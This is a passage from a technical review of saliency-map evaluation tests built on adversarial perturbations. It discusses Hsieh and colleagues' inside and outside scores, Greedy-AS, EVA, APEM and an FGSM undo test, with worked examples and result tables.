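and one score therefore fixes the other. In a deep network they can disagree. Suppose that a score is the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, that the prediction flips when the score drops below 0.5, and that a map marks only the first input. No change to the first input alone flips the prediction, so the inside score is infinite and the map looks useless. No change to the second input alone flips it either, so the outside score is also infinite and the map looks perfect.

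The first input is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Hsieh and colleagues link the outside score to sufficiency and the inside score to necessity, though they call their maps only "loosely" necessary and sufficient.

The test also has a targeted form, in which the attack must make the classifier predict a chosen class t. This form is used to explain why the classifier predicted y rather than t. For the handwritten 7, the important region is in the upper left when t is 9. It moves to the lower right when t is 2, because a horizontal stroke there would complete the 2.

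### From one mask to a curve

A map ranks all the pixels, so a test at a single K would ignore most of the ranking. Hsieh and colleagues repeat the two measurements at nine mask sizes, from 5 to 45 per cent of the values, using masked PGD and a binary search over the length of the perturbation. They average the results over the images, plot them against K and compute the area under each curve:

AUC = Σ (yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁)/2 × (Kᵢ − Kᵢ₋₁)

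Here yᵢ is the average smallest perturbation at mask size Kᵢ. A good saliency map has a small area under the inside curve and a large area under the outside curve.

Small masks contribute most to the inside score because attacks confined to them need the largest perturbations. In a linear classifier with weights of equal size, the inside value is 4.5 times the whole-image minimum at K = 5 per cent and 1.5 times at 45 per cent. Over the same range, the outside value rises only from 1.03 to 1.35 times the minimum, because even the largest mask leaves more than half the image open to attack.

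Sometimes no valid change to the pixels inside the mask flips the classification. In the four-pixel example, the third pixel alone would have to change by 0.6, but it starts at 0.5 and can't change by more than 0.5 in a valid image. The definition above doesn't limit pixel values, so it gives 0.6 even though the resulting image is invalid. A tester who enforces the limit has to decide what number to record when no flip exists, and too small a number would favour bad maps.

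### What the scores were

Hsieh and colleagues tested nine rankings on 100 random images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 100 from ImageNet. The MNIST network was 99 per cent accurate, and the ImageNet network was a standard ResNet.

Several of the maps are new to this report. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. SHAP removes pixels in different combinations and uses game theory to divide the effect among them, while leave-one-out removes pixels one at a time. Meaningful perturbation optimises a continuous mask over the image. The counterfactual method searches for a small change to the image that gives a different prediction, and its map marks the changed pixels. Greedy-AS is Hsieh and colleagues' own method.

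| Map | MNIST inside (low is good) | MNIST outside (high is good) | ImageNet inside (low is good) | ImageNet outside (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Expected gradients | 91.05 | 93.24 | 48.82 | 26.88 |
| Counterfactual | 102.81 | 69.88 | 46.10 | 27.12 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
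| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 176.61 | 78.58 | 158.01 | 21.56 |
| Random order | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |

On the digits, a random order came last on both scores, as expected. On ImageNet, it came last on the outside score, but its inside score of 56.11 was better than those of leave-one-out, SHAP and meaningful perturbation. The plain gradient, which many researchers include only as a baseline, was close to the best on both ImageNet scores.

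### Why the plain gradient did well

Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient does well because it needs no reference value, unlike leave-one-out, which replaces pixels with zero. But integrated gradients also used zero as its reference, and its inside score on ImageNet was within 2 per cent of the plain gradient's.

The ImageNet scores divide more clearly by whether a map is based on small changes or on removing or masking pixels. For attacks inside the highlighted pixels, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, expected gradients and the counterfactual map scored between 45 and 49, while the three maps based on removal or masking scored between 58 and 158.

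This result fits the tendency of small gradient attacks to favour gradient maps. In a linear classifier, the K pixels with the largest absolute weights give the lowest possible inside score and the highest possible outside score for every K, so the plain gradient is the best possible map for this test. A deep network behaves most like a linear classifier when the perturbations are small, and these were very small. The curve spans 40 percentage points of K, so the plain gradient's area of 45.53 corresponds to an average perturbation length of 1.14. Spread evenly over a quarter of the values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a change of 1.5 levels out of 255 per value, or a third of a level if the length was measured on the network's rescaled inputs.

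So the gradient's good result is partly due to how the test is designed. The gradient is still a good guide to which pixels are decisive, if "decisive" means sensitive to small changes. But the result gives little reason to prefer the gradient to SHAP for someone who wants to know what would happen if the pixels were removed.

### Why a random order beat some maps

A random mask of 10 per cent of the pixels contains, on average, 10 per cent of the sum of the squared gradients. In a linear classifier, a map does worse than random on the inside score if its mask contains less than that share. Leave-one-out and SHAP may have selected such masks, because ranking pixels by the effect of removing them can give quite different results from ranking them by the effect of small changes.

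Noise is a simpler explanation for SHAP. Hsieh and colleagues describe its ImageNet maps as rather noisy, and a mostly noisy map should score about the same as a random order. SHAP's outside score fits this well, at 18.25 against 17.98 for random. Noise alone doesn't explain the result for leave-one-out, which clearly beat random on the outside score.

The layout of the mask could matter too. Random pixels are scattered over the whole photograph, so the attack can reach every patch the network processes. A map that marks one compact region confines the attack to that region. This might be why meaningful perturbation did almost three times as badly as random inside the highlighted pixels, despite beating it outside them. Scattering is less useful on the digits because many pixels are empty border. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, for instance by comparing each map with randomly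 placed masks of the same shape.

With many pixels, the linear account predicts that a random order's inside score will be about 1.9 times its outside score, but on ImageNet the ratio was 3.1. Either the gradient changed over the longer perturbations that small masks require, or PGD was less successful inside those masks. The gaps between random, leave-one-out and SHAP are only 2 to 4 points on 100 images, and the published significance tests compare other maps only with Greedy-AS, so they don't cover these gaps.

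### Greedy-AS, a map built for the test

If a map's quality is its score on this test, one can search directly for the map with the best score. The obvious method, which Hsieh and colleagues call Greedy, starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever pixel lowers the inside score most, or raises the outside score most. It fails when pixels matter only in combination. In the example where the score is the larger of two inputs, changing either input alone achieves nothing, so Greedy has no basis for picking either one.

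Greedy-AS ("AS" stands for aggregation score) judges each pixel in company:

1. Draw random subsets of the pixels that the search has not yet chosen. The experiments used 5,000.
2. Add each subset to the chosen pixels and find the smallest attack for the combined set.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the size of the attack from which pixels were in the subset. Each pixel's coefficient estimates its average contribution, a quantity that game theorists call the Banzhaf value.
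4. Add the 5 per cent of pixels with the best coefficients to the chosen set, and repeat.

The regression and the repeated selection both help. On ImageNet, Greedy had an inside score of 58.45 (lower is better), worse than a random order. Running the regression once, without repeated selection, gave 47.07, and Greedy-AS gave 43.97. But Greedy-AS took 136 seconds to find the top 20 per cent of an ImageNet picture, compared with 0.024 seconds for a plain gradient map.

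Despite the extra computation, Greedy-AS beat the gradient's inside score on ImageNet by only 1.56 points, a difference that was not significant in a t-test at the 95 per cent level. Its leads over the gradient on the ImageNet outside score and on both digit scores were significant.

### Whether other tests answer the charge of circularity

A map built to optimise a score should do well on it, as Hsieh and colleagues accept, so they offer the insertion and deletion tests as more objective evidence. When the replacement values were random, Greedy-AS had the best insertion score on both image collections and the best deletion score on the digits. On ImageNet, its deletion score was significantly worse than SHAP's and not significantly different from the plain gradient's.

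The favourable results for Greedy-AS depend partly on the use of random replacement values. When the digit pixels were replaced with black instead, its deletion score was 252.44, where lower is better. That was worse than SHAP (66.36), leave-one-out (119.91) and even the plain gradient (214.81). Some of the pixels that Greedy-AS marks are already black, so blackening them has no effect, which is a fault of the deletion test as much as of the map.

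Hsieh and colleagues also argue that optimising their scores roughly optimises a lower bound on the insertion and deletion scores, because an attack is the worst case of any perturbation. If so, the insertion and deletion tests would not be independent evidence. But the argument only works for replacements no larger than the attack. An outside score of 2 means that no perturbation smaller than 2 can change the predicted class when applied to the other pixels, and replacing half the image with random values usually changes it by far more than that.

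A later comparison by a different group was much less favourable to Greedy-AS. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, tested eleven kinds of map, also with random replacement values. Greedy-AS had the best inside score on the digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the worst insertion and deletion scores on the digits and the worst insertion score on ImageNet. The group was promoting a rival method and used other networks, so these results don't simply overturn the earlier ones. They do show that a good inside score needn't carry over to other tests.

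Hsieh and colleagues also reset the last layer of a network to random values and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects the network should change a great deal. The rank correlation was 0.18 for Greedy-AS, 0.30 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for leave-one-out, so Greedy-AS depends on the network. Greedy-AS is also unstable. On the digits, a slight change to the image could replace 61 per cent of its top pixels, compared with 45 per cent for the gradient and 20 per cent for expected gradients. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to the network's sensitivity. None of these results removes the circularity, because the case for Greedy-AS still depends on accepting that susceptibility to small attacks is the right meaning of importance.

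### An attack gives only an upper limit

Like any attack, PGD gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, so every measured score is at least as high as the true score. Finding the exact minimum for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

A weak attack makes a map look worse on the inside score and better on the outside score. It can also reverse the ranking of two maps. For example, PGD might find inside minima of 1.0 and 1.2 when the true values are 0.9 and 0.8.

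Fel and colleagues think this explains why Greedy-AS had a better inside score than their own method on the digits. Greedy-AS uses PGD to choose its pixels, and the test uses PGD to score them. The map may therefore highlight pixels where PGD works well rather than pixels where a smaller perturbation exists but is hard to find.

#### Bounds that cover every perturbation

Verification methods give a lower bound on the size of the smallest attack. They calculate a range that must contain the network's output for every perturbation up to a given size, without testing each one. In the four-pixel example, moving each pixel by at most 0.05 changes the margin by at most 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. The margin therefore stays between 0.2 and 1.0, so no perturbation of that size can flip the prediction.

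The simplest method for a deep network, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each pixel and works out the range of each unit layer by layer. The computed range always contains the true one but is often too wide. For example, if two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a range from −1 to 1 because it ignores the fact that the two units vary together. Such errors build up over many layers. Tighter methods bound each unit with linear functions instead of fixed numbers, but require more computation. Hsieh and colleagues knew of these methods but chose PGD because verification was too slow and its bounds on ordinary networks were often loose.

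#### EVA

Fel and colleagues used verification to make saliency maps with a method called EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis). It starts from what they call the adversarial overlap, the highest value that a rival class's score minus the original class's score can reach within a budget. This is the lowest possible margin with the sign reversed. EVA computes a verified upper limit on the overlap twice, once with every pixel free to change and once with a group of pixels held fixed, and takes the difference as the group's importance.

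If each pixel in the four-pixel classifier can move by 0.1, the lowest possible margin is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the overlap is 0.2. Fixing the first pixel raises the lowest margin to 0.2 and reduces the overlap to −0.2, so that pixel scores 0.4, the drop in overlap. The second pixel scores 0.2 and the other two score 0.1 each, in proportion to the absolute weights. If the upper limit on the overlap is zero or less, no flip is possible within the budget, which an attack can't guarantee.

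Fel and colleagues also prove that EVA is optimal for the inside score when K is large enough, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the proof. The proof assumes that there is a single closest perturbation that flips the prediction, and that the budget equals that perturbation's size. Every pixel the perturbation changes then gets a positive score, and every other pixel gets zero. Once K is large enough to include all the changed pixels, no other set of K pixels can do better.

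The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems. In the four-pixel example, the closest ℓ2 perturbation changes all four pixels, so the guarantee applies only at K = 4, where every ranking gets the same score. An ℓ2 attack on a photograph also typically changes almost every pixel, but Hsieh and colleagues' curve stops at 45 per cent. The proof uses the exact overlap, while EVA computes only an upper limit. The experiments on digits and CIFAR-10 also used a fixed budget of 0.5 instead of matching it to each image's closest flip.

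The measured inside scores were close to those of the plain gradient. They are on a different scale from Hsieh and colleagues' scores, but a low score is again good.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.769 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.385 | 0.818 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.612 |
| EVA | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.758 |

EVA did much better on other tests, with the best insertion and deletion scores on the digits. Tighter verification improved its maps. Going from interval bounds alone to a combination of three methods lowered its inside score on the digits from 0.077 to 0.069 and its deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089. But a version that used random sampling instead of verification had slightly better inside scores than EVA, 0.067 on the digits and 0.022 on CIFAR-10, so a good inside score doesn't seem to depend on the guarantee.

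Verification only works on problems of limited size, so Fel and colleagues scored the cells of a 12 by 12 grid instead of single pixels. ImageNet was still too large a problem for full verification. They sampled random perturbations, recorded the range of values in the network's second-to-last layer, and verified only the part of the network after it. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the ImageNet version has no guarantee. It still took 6,454 seconds to make 100 maps. For Greedy-AS, one of the paper's tables lists 18,005 seconds and another lists 180,056. On the digits, EVA took 1.29 seconds and Greedy-AS took 335.

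EVA also leaves the test itself unverified. Fel and colleagues still used PGD to measure the inside scores in the table, so those scores are upper limits for every map, including EVA's. A verified lower limit for each mask would show how much too high the scores might be, and could settle whether one map really beats another.

### How the scores depend on the network

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, computed the inside score for networks with the same design but different amounts of training. Their digit networks were 99.1 and 69.0 per cent accurate, and their CIFAR-10 networks were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate. The well-trained networks had much lower scores. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that the score largely reflects how easy the network is to attack.

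The inside score measures how small an attack on the highlighted pixels can be and still change the network's prediction. Some testers treat a low score as a sign that a map is robust, meaning that similar images get similar maps, but Hsieh and colleagues didn't design the score to measure that. A faithful map of a fragile network should have a low inside score. Because the score depends on the network, testers can use it to compare maps for the same network and images, but they can't compare scores from different networks.

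Averaging over images has the same problem, because an image with a large margin contributes more to the total than one close to the decision boundary. Dividing each score by the size of the smallest perturbation of the whole image would correct this. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel alone would then score 0.15/0.128 = 1.17 and the last two pixels would score 3.3. Multiplying the margin by ten would not change either score.

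Kiourti and colleagues also found the inside score and Greedy-AS slow to compute. They had to reduce the number of samples to finish either one within hours, and they gave up on both for chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels.

### Counting flips at a fixed budget

Counting the flips inside each map's mask at one fixed budget takes less computation than finding the smallest attack, because it needs no binary search. It also gives a usable result when an attack fails, since the image counts as not flipped.

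Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, came close to this idea, though they used it to improve an attack. Their maps combine the gradients and coarse grids from a late layer over several enlarged copies of the image. They then ran PGD towards the class that the network considered least likely, minimising

L(x + δ, t) + 50 · ‖δ ⊙ (1 − M)‖₂

where M is the saliency map, scaled from 0 to 1. The perturbation can grow freely where the map is 1 and pays a penalty elsewhere. This is a softer restriction than a mask, since the attack may still change unmarked pixels if the gain is worth it. On ResNet-50, the penalty cut the size of the perturbation by an average of 56.5 per cent, while the attack kept a fooling confidence of 99.99 per cent.

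Jalwana and colleagues take the reduction in perturbation as a sign that the map is precise, but it could have another cause. Restricting an attack can never reduce the size of the smallest perturbation that works, so a reduction of more than half means that the ordinary PGD attack was using much more perturbation than necessary. A penalty based on a poor map might also have removed much of the excess, so the result isn't evidence for the map unless it is compared with the reduction from a rival or random map.

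Gowrisankar and Thing (2023), in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, compared saliency maps by how often attacking the pixels they highlighted flipped the detector's classification. They divided each face into 100 segments and attacked only the segment that the map scored highest, about 1 per cent of the pixels. The black-box attack estimated the gradient from the detector's outputs and had a stated budget of 16/255. Unusually, they took the map from a real photograph and attacked the same segment in the matching fake, because they reasoned that features making a face look real should help a fake pass.

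The detector XceptionNet correctly classified 84 per cent of one set of fakes before the attack. This fell to 32.28 per cent when the segment was chosen with Grad-CAM, and to between 53.14 and 61.57 per cent with four other methods, including RISE and LIME. On Celeb-DF, a second collection, a method based on integrated gradients lowered the score most, to 19.64 per cent, compared with 21.94 per cent for Grad-CAM. For another detector, MesoNet, RISE was the least effective of the five methods on one kind of fake and the most effective on another, though each kind had its own version of MesoNet.

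These differences are large, but Gowrisankar and Thing included no randomly chosen segment, so the results don't show that the weaker maps do better than chance. Their printed algorithm also applies the limit of 16/255 to each step of 1/255 instead of to the total change. If the code does the same, 50 steps could change a pixel value by as much as 50/255, an error much like the one Fort found in another attack. Gowrisankar and Thing add that the test needs a matching real video for every fake and may not work on detectors that resist attacks.

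A fixed budget can also be so large that nearly every attack succeeds, which leaves even a perfect map little room to do better than a mediocre one. *DDSA* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used integrated gradients to choose which pixels to attack, aiming to make robustness tests more efficient. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of PGD flipped 98.77 per cent of predictions when they could change the whole image and 93.96 per cent when they could change only the top 40 per cent of pixels. With 60 steps, the figures were 99.87 and 98.64 per cent. The drop was larger for single-step FGSM, from 84.36 per cent with the whole image to 76.06 per cent with the top pixels. The paper also compared the chosen pixels with random ones, using the classifier's loss instead of the number of flips. The loss was higher for the pixels that integrated gradients chose at every mask size tested.

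## Scaling or undoing an attack in the order of the map

To confine an attack to a mask, the tester has to choose a cut-off for which pixels count as highlighted, and the attack then treats all of those pixels alike. Two other tests avoid the cut-off by attacking the whole image. One uses the map to set how much each pixel changes. The other changes every pixel by the same amount, and the tester then restores the pixels in an order set by the map.

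### APEM: the map sets the size of each change

Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed the first of these tests and called it the Adversarial Perturbation Explanation Measure (APEM). It takes a map R with scores between 0 and 1 and divides each score by their sum, ‖R‖₁, so that every map has the same total to distribute. The sign of the loss gradient supplies the direction of each change:

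x′ = x + ε · (R / ‖R‖₁) ⊙ sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the predicted class. The tester raises ε until the prediction flips and records that strength as ε⁻. The tester then repeats the attack with the inverted map, 1 − R, which moves the low-scoring pixels most, and records ε⁺. The score is the average gap over n images:

APEM = (1/n) Σ (ε⁺ − ε⁻)

An attack scaled by a good map should flip the prediction at a low strength, and one scaled by the map's inverse should flip it only at a high strength, so a large gap between the two strengths is good. If all the scores in R were equal, the formula would be the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a rescaled ε.

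In the four-pixel example, the margin is 0.6 and the absolute weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, the gradient map is (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and dividing by its sum gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). An attack of strength ε lowers the margin by (2 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125)ε = 2.75ε, so ε⁻ = 0.6/2.75 = 0.218. The inverted map is (0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75), and dividing by its sum gives (0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.375). This lowers the margin by 1.25ε, so ε⁺ = 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 and the gap is 0.262.

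For any linear classifier, the attack strength needed is the margin divided by an average of the absolute weights in which each pixel counts in proportion to its score. A map of random noise and its inverse both give roughly the ordinary average, so the gap for noise should be close to zero. A negative gap means the inverted map is the better guide to the prediction.

Valle and colleagues included the inverted map to penalise maps that mark a few important pixels and miss others. The four-pixel classifier shows how this works, and also a side effect:

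| Map | ε⁻ | ε⁺ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.218 | 0.48 | 0.262 |
| First pixel only (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| First two pixels (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Last two pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

Marking only the first pixel gives the lowest possible ε⁻, but the second pixel then helps the inverted attack and lowers ε⁺. The map that marks both pixels does better overall. The gradient map's scores match the weights exactly, but it has a smaller gap than either of these cruder maps. Its middling scores direct part of the attack to less sensitive pixels and leave part of the second pixel's influence to the inverted attack. APEM therefore depends on a map's contrast as well as on whether its scores are right.

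### What APEM found

Valle and colleagues tested six kinds of map on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, using 5,000 photographs that it classified correctly. They capped each map's scores at the 99th percentile, multiplied them by the image's brightness and combined the three colour channels into one. The table gives each method's median gap, its median before the multiplication by brightness and its median on a second network, a ResNet. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

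| Map | VGG-16 | VGG-16, before multiplying by brightness | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81 | 105 | 62 |
| Guided backpropagation | 43 | 53 | 28 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 41 | 51 | not tested |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 31 | 42 | 19 |
| Grad-CAM | 20 | 41 | 21 |
| SmoothGrad | 16 | 28 | 15 |

The plain gradient came first on both networks by a wide margin. The linear account predicts something like this, since the attack is most efficient when the largest changes fall on the pixels with the largest gradients. As with the inside score, the gradient has an advantage because the attack in the test follows the gradient.

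Multiplying the map by pixel brightness lowered every median and halved Grad-CAM's. People do this because the map then follows the shapes in the photograph and is easier to read. But it gives bright pixels higher scores relative to dark ones, even though a small attack can change either as easily. Valle and colleagues conclude that common ways of tidying a map discard information that affects the prediction. Their results support this, at least if "information" means sensitivity to small changes.

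The gradient map did not score best on every image, and on one photograph of a parachute its gap was negative. It highlighted the strings and the clouds, while LRP and SmoothGrad highlighted the person and the canopy and scored better. Valle and colleagues suggest that the gradient was strong locally but a poor indicator of what would change the class. APEM takes its signs from the original image and keeps moving in the same direction until the label changes, so a pixel whose gradient soon fades can receive a large change that has little effect.

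#### The gap also measures confidence

In a linear classifier, doubling the margin doubles ε⁻, ε⁺ and the gap between them, even though the map stays the same. Real networks behave similarly. On 5,000 photographs that VGG-16 misclassified, usually with less confidence, the median gap fell from 81 to 25 for the gradient, from 41 to 11 for LRP and from 16 to 4 for SmoothGrad. The methods ranked in the same order, but a map for a confident prediction scores higher than an equally good map for a less confident one. Valle and colleagues therefore warn against comparing gaps across networks.

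They also propose using the gap to judge whether a prediction is reliable. On correctly classified images, the gradient map's gap had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the network's loss, so images with large gaps tended to have low losses. But the network's confidence, which can be computed without an attack, predicts the loss better. Over correctly and incorrectly classified images together, the correlation with the loss was −0.70 for the confidence and −0.54 for the gap.

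#### Cleaning a map until the score drops

Valle and colleagues used APEM to remove clutter from maps. Their filter repeatedly sets the lowest remaining scores to zero and recomputes the gap, stopping just before the gap would fall. On their example photographs, the filter erased grass, stones and water from the maps and left the main objects. They take this as evidence that the background was irrelevant to the predictions.

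The four-pixel classifier shows why that doesn't follow. Setting the last two scores in the gradient map to zero raises the gap from 0.262 to 0.32, so the filter erases them. Erasing the second pixel's score as well would lower the gap to 0.30, so the filter stops there. Yet blackening the two pixels whose scores were erased flips the prediction. The filter erases scores that are too low to raise the gap, and a large background can contain many low-scoring pixels that together have a considerable effect.

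### Undoing the attack pixel by pixel

Nieradzik and colleagues use only the order of the scores, so a map's contrast makes no difference. Their test starts from a fully attacked image and repairs it:

1. Run FGSM once, moving every colour value up or down by 1/255.
2. Record the probability of the image's original class, which the attack has lowered.
3. Give the highest-scoring pixels in the map their original values back, and record the probability again.
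4. Continue down the map until the whole image is restored, then compute the area under the probability curve.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability recovers early and the area is large.

For the four-pixel classifier, 1/255 is too small to flip the label, so this example uses ε = 0.1. The attack lowers the margin by 0.8, from 0.6 to −0.2. Restoring the first pixel adds 0.4, restoring the second adds 0.2, and restoring each of the last two adds 0.1. The gradient map restores the pixels in that order, which raises the margin to 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the original label returns after the first pixel. A map that restores them in the reverse order gives margins of −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The average height of the margin curve is 0.325 for the gradient map's order, 0.075 for the reverse order, and 0.2 on average for a random order.

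In a linear classifier, restoring a pixel recovers ε times its absolute weight, whatever its brightness, so the best order is that of the plain gradient map. The exception is at the ends of the colour range. For example, if the attack would darken a pixel that is already black, the pixel does not change, and restoring it recovers nothing even if the network is sensitive to it.

Halfway through the repair, the remaining perturbation lies entirely on the half of the pixels with the lowest saliency. The test therefore resembles Hsieh and colleagues' outside score, but it uses a fixed perturbation budget instead of searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. FGSM computes its gradient only once, on the original image, so the partly repaired image is exactly what FGSM would have produced if it had been confined to the unrestored pixels. A single gradient computation is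 thus enough for the whole series of masked attacks.

### Deletion as a very large attack

Nieradzik and colleagues point out that blacking out an image is a kind of ℓ∞ attack. If FGSM has a budget of 255/255 and the loss gradient is negative at every pixel, every value moves down by 1, and clipping to the valid range leaves a black image. The deletion test applies this change a few pixels at a time, starting with those the map scores highest. The insertion test can start from the black image and restore the original pixels in the same order.

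On this view, the old tests and the new one differ in both the size and the direction of the change, and the direction matters as much as the size. Blackening the four-pixel image moves the second pixel down, which raises the margin by 1 because that pixel's weight is negative, and the margin ends at −1.4. A real attack with ε = 1 would move that pixel up to white, and the margin would end at −3.4. Blackening is therefore a large perturbation, but it isn't chosen to do the most damage for its size.

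### Scores for 16 maps on 15 networks

Nieradzik and colleagues trained or downloaded five convolutional networks for each of three image collections: ImageNet, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays. On each network, they tested maps from 14 saliency methods and two control maps (random noise and the output of the Canny edge detector). The Canny detector outlines shapes in an image without using the network.

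The table gives average scores for seven of the methods and both controls. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently from Grad-CAM, ReciproCAM is a related method that uses no gradients, and blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred image instead of a black one.

| Map | Undoing FGSM (high is good) | Insertion on a blurred image (high is good) | Insertion on black (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
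|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.295 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.371 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.772 | 0.679 | 0.321 |
| ReciproCAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.310 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.454 | 0.758 | 0.521 | 0.266 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.401 | 0.332 |
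| Random noise | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

SmoothGrad and the plain gradient came first and second on all three image collections when averaged over the networks. Their overall scores differ by only 0.018, but SmoothGrad led in almost all 15 settings. SmoothGrad came last in APEM, for which Valle and colleagues had prepared its maps differently.

The same two maps did badly when Nieradzik and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image. SmoothGrad ranked twelfth of the 14 real methods and the plain gradient ranked last. On a black canvas, the plain gradient scored below the edge detector. The choice of test can therefore move a method from the top of the ranking to the bottom, on the same networks and photographs. Nieradzik and colleagues offer several reasons to trust the undo test more.

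### The noise control

Their first reason is that any sound test should rank random noise last and the edge detector second to last. The undo test did so in all 15 settings. Deletion ranked noise last in only 2 settings and the edge detector second to last in 3. The counts were 11 and 4 for insertion on a black canvas, and 12 for both with insertion on a blurred image.

The noise half of this control is hard to dispute, and it exposes a weakness in deletion. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise found that existing ways of altering images often fail to separate valid maps from random ones. Deletion and insertion are still used, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports both but cautions that they give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

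The edge detector is a less certain control. Networks respond to edges, so a map of edges could mark many of the right pixels by luck. Requiring it to rank below all 14 real methods assumes that each of them marks the right pixels better than an edge detector does.

A removal test can also pass the noise control without an attack. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with an extreme black value, outside the range of real scans, a random order scored 0.355 and six maps from five saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead left the pixel values alone and stopped the network from attending to the removed patches, the random order scored 0.512 and every map scored below 0.45, with the best two at 0.336. Even replacing patches with the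 darkest value in each scan, rather than the extreme black, gave 0.476 for the random order and 0.323 for the best map. The classifier was only 57 per cent accurate and the study covers a single medical task, but it shows that removal tests can separate maps from noise when the removal method is well chosen.

Passing the control is a minimum requirement. A test that scored maps only by their resemblance to the gradient would also rank noise last every time, but it would not show whether Grad-CAM is better than integrated gradients at finding the evidence for a class.

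### Consistency between networks

The second reason is that the undo test's rankings agree better from one setting to another. Nieradzik and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over all pairs of settings, τ was 0.466 for the undo test, 0.432 for insertion on a blurred image, 0.353 for insertion on black and 0.236 for deletion. This means that rankings from two settings agreed, on average, on the order of about 73 per cent of pairs of methods under the undo test and about 62 per cent under deletion.

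Some of this agreement probably comes from the controls. If the rankings include all 16 maps, as the description suggests, 29 of the 120 pairs involve noise or the edge detector, and the undo test orders those 29 the same way every time. Without them, τ is about 0.30 for the 14 real methods, which means the rankings agree on roughly 65 per cent of pairs. That is better than chance but far from a stable ranking. Much of the undo test's lead over deletion may also just reflect that it passed the noise control.

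A correct test does not have to be consistent either. A saliency method may work well on one network and badly on another, and a good test would then rank it differently on each. But a test with a constant bias can give very consistent rankings. For example, the undo test could favour gradient maps on all 15 networks because the gradient always gives the best order for a linear classifier.

### Whether a smooth curve shows a valid test

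The third reason concerns the shape of the curves. Nieradzik and colleagues argue that the probability of an image's class should never fall as a tester restores the image, because restoring pixels cannot remove information. They interpret a fall as a sign of distribution shift, in which the network mistakes the altered pixels for something else. Their monotonicity score is the share of steps at which the curve moves in the expected direction or stays level. It was 0.967 for the undo test, 0.671 for insertion on black, 0.654 for insertion on a blurred image and 0.648 for deletion. They also measured how unevenly the probability changes from step to step, where a lower score means a smoother curve. The undo test scored 0.891, and the other three scored between 1.238 and 1.712.

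The four-pixel classifier raises a doubt about this reading. Inserting its pixels on a black canvas in the order of the gradient map raises the margin from −1.4 to 0.6 with the first pixel, lowers it to −0.4 with the second, and raises it to 0.1 and then 0.6 with the third and fourth. The margin falls at the second pixel because that pixel is evidence against the class. Distribution shift does not cause the fall, since a linear classifier applies the same rule to every image.

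The undo test avoids such falls by construction. FGSM moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the margin, so undoing any of these moves raises it, as long as the network stays nearly linear. In the earlier example, the margin rises at every step in both orders, including the one that restores the least important pixels first. A high monotonicity score therefore shows that the perturbation was small enough for the gradient's signs to stay correct. This is useful information about the attack, but a useless map would score equally well. Even a test that left every image unchanged would produce a flat curve and get perfect scores for both monotonicity and smoothness.

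#### Whether the attacked image is still ordinary

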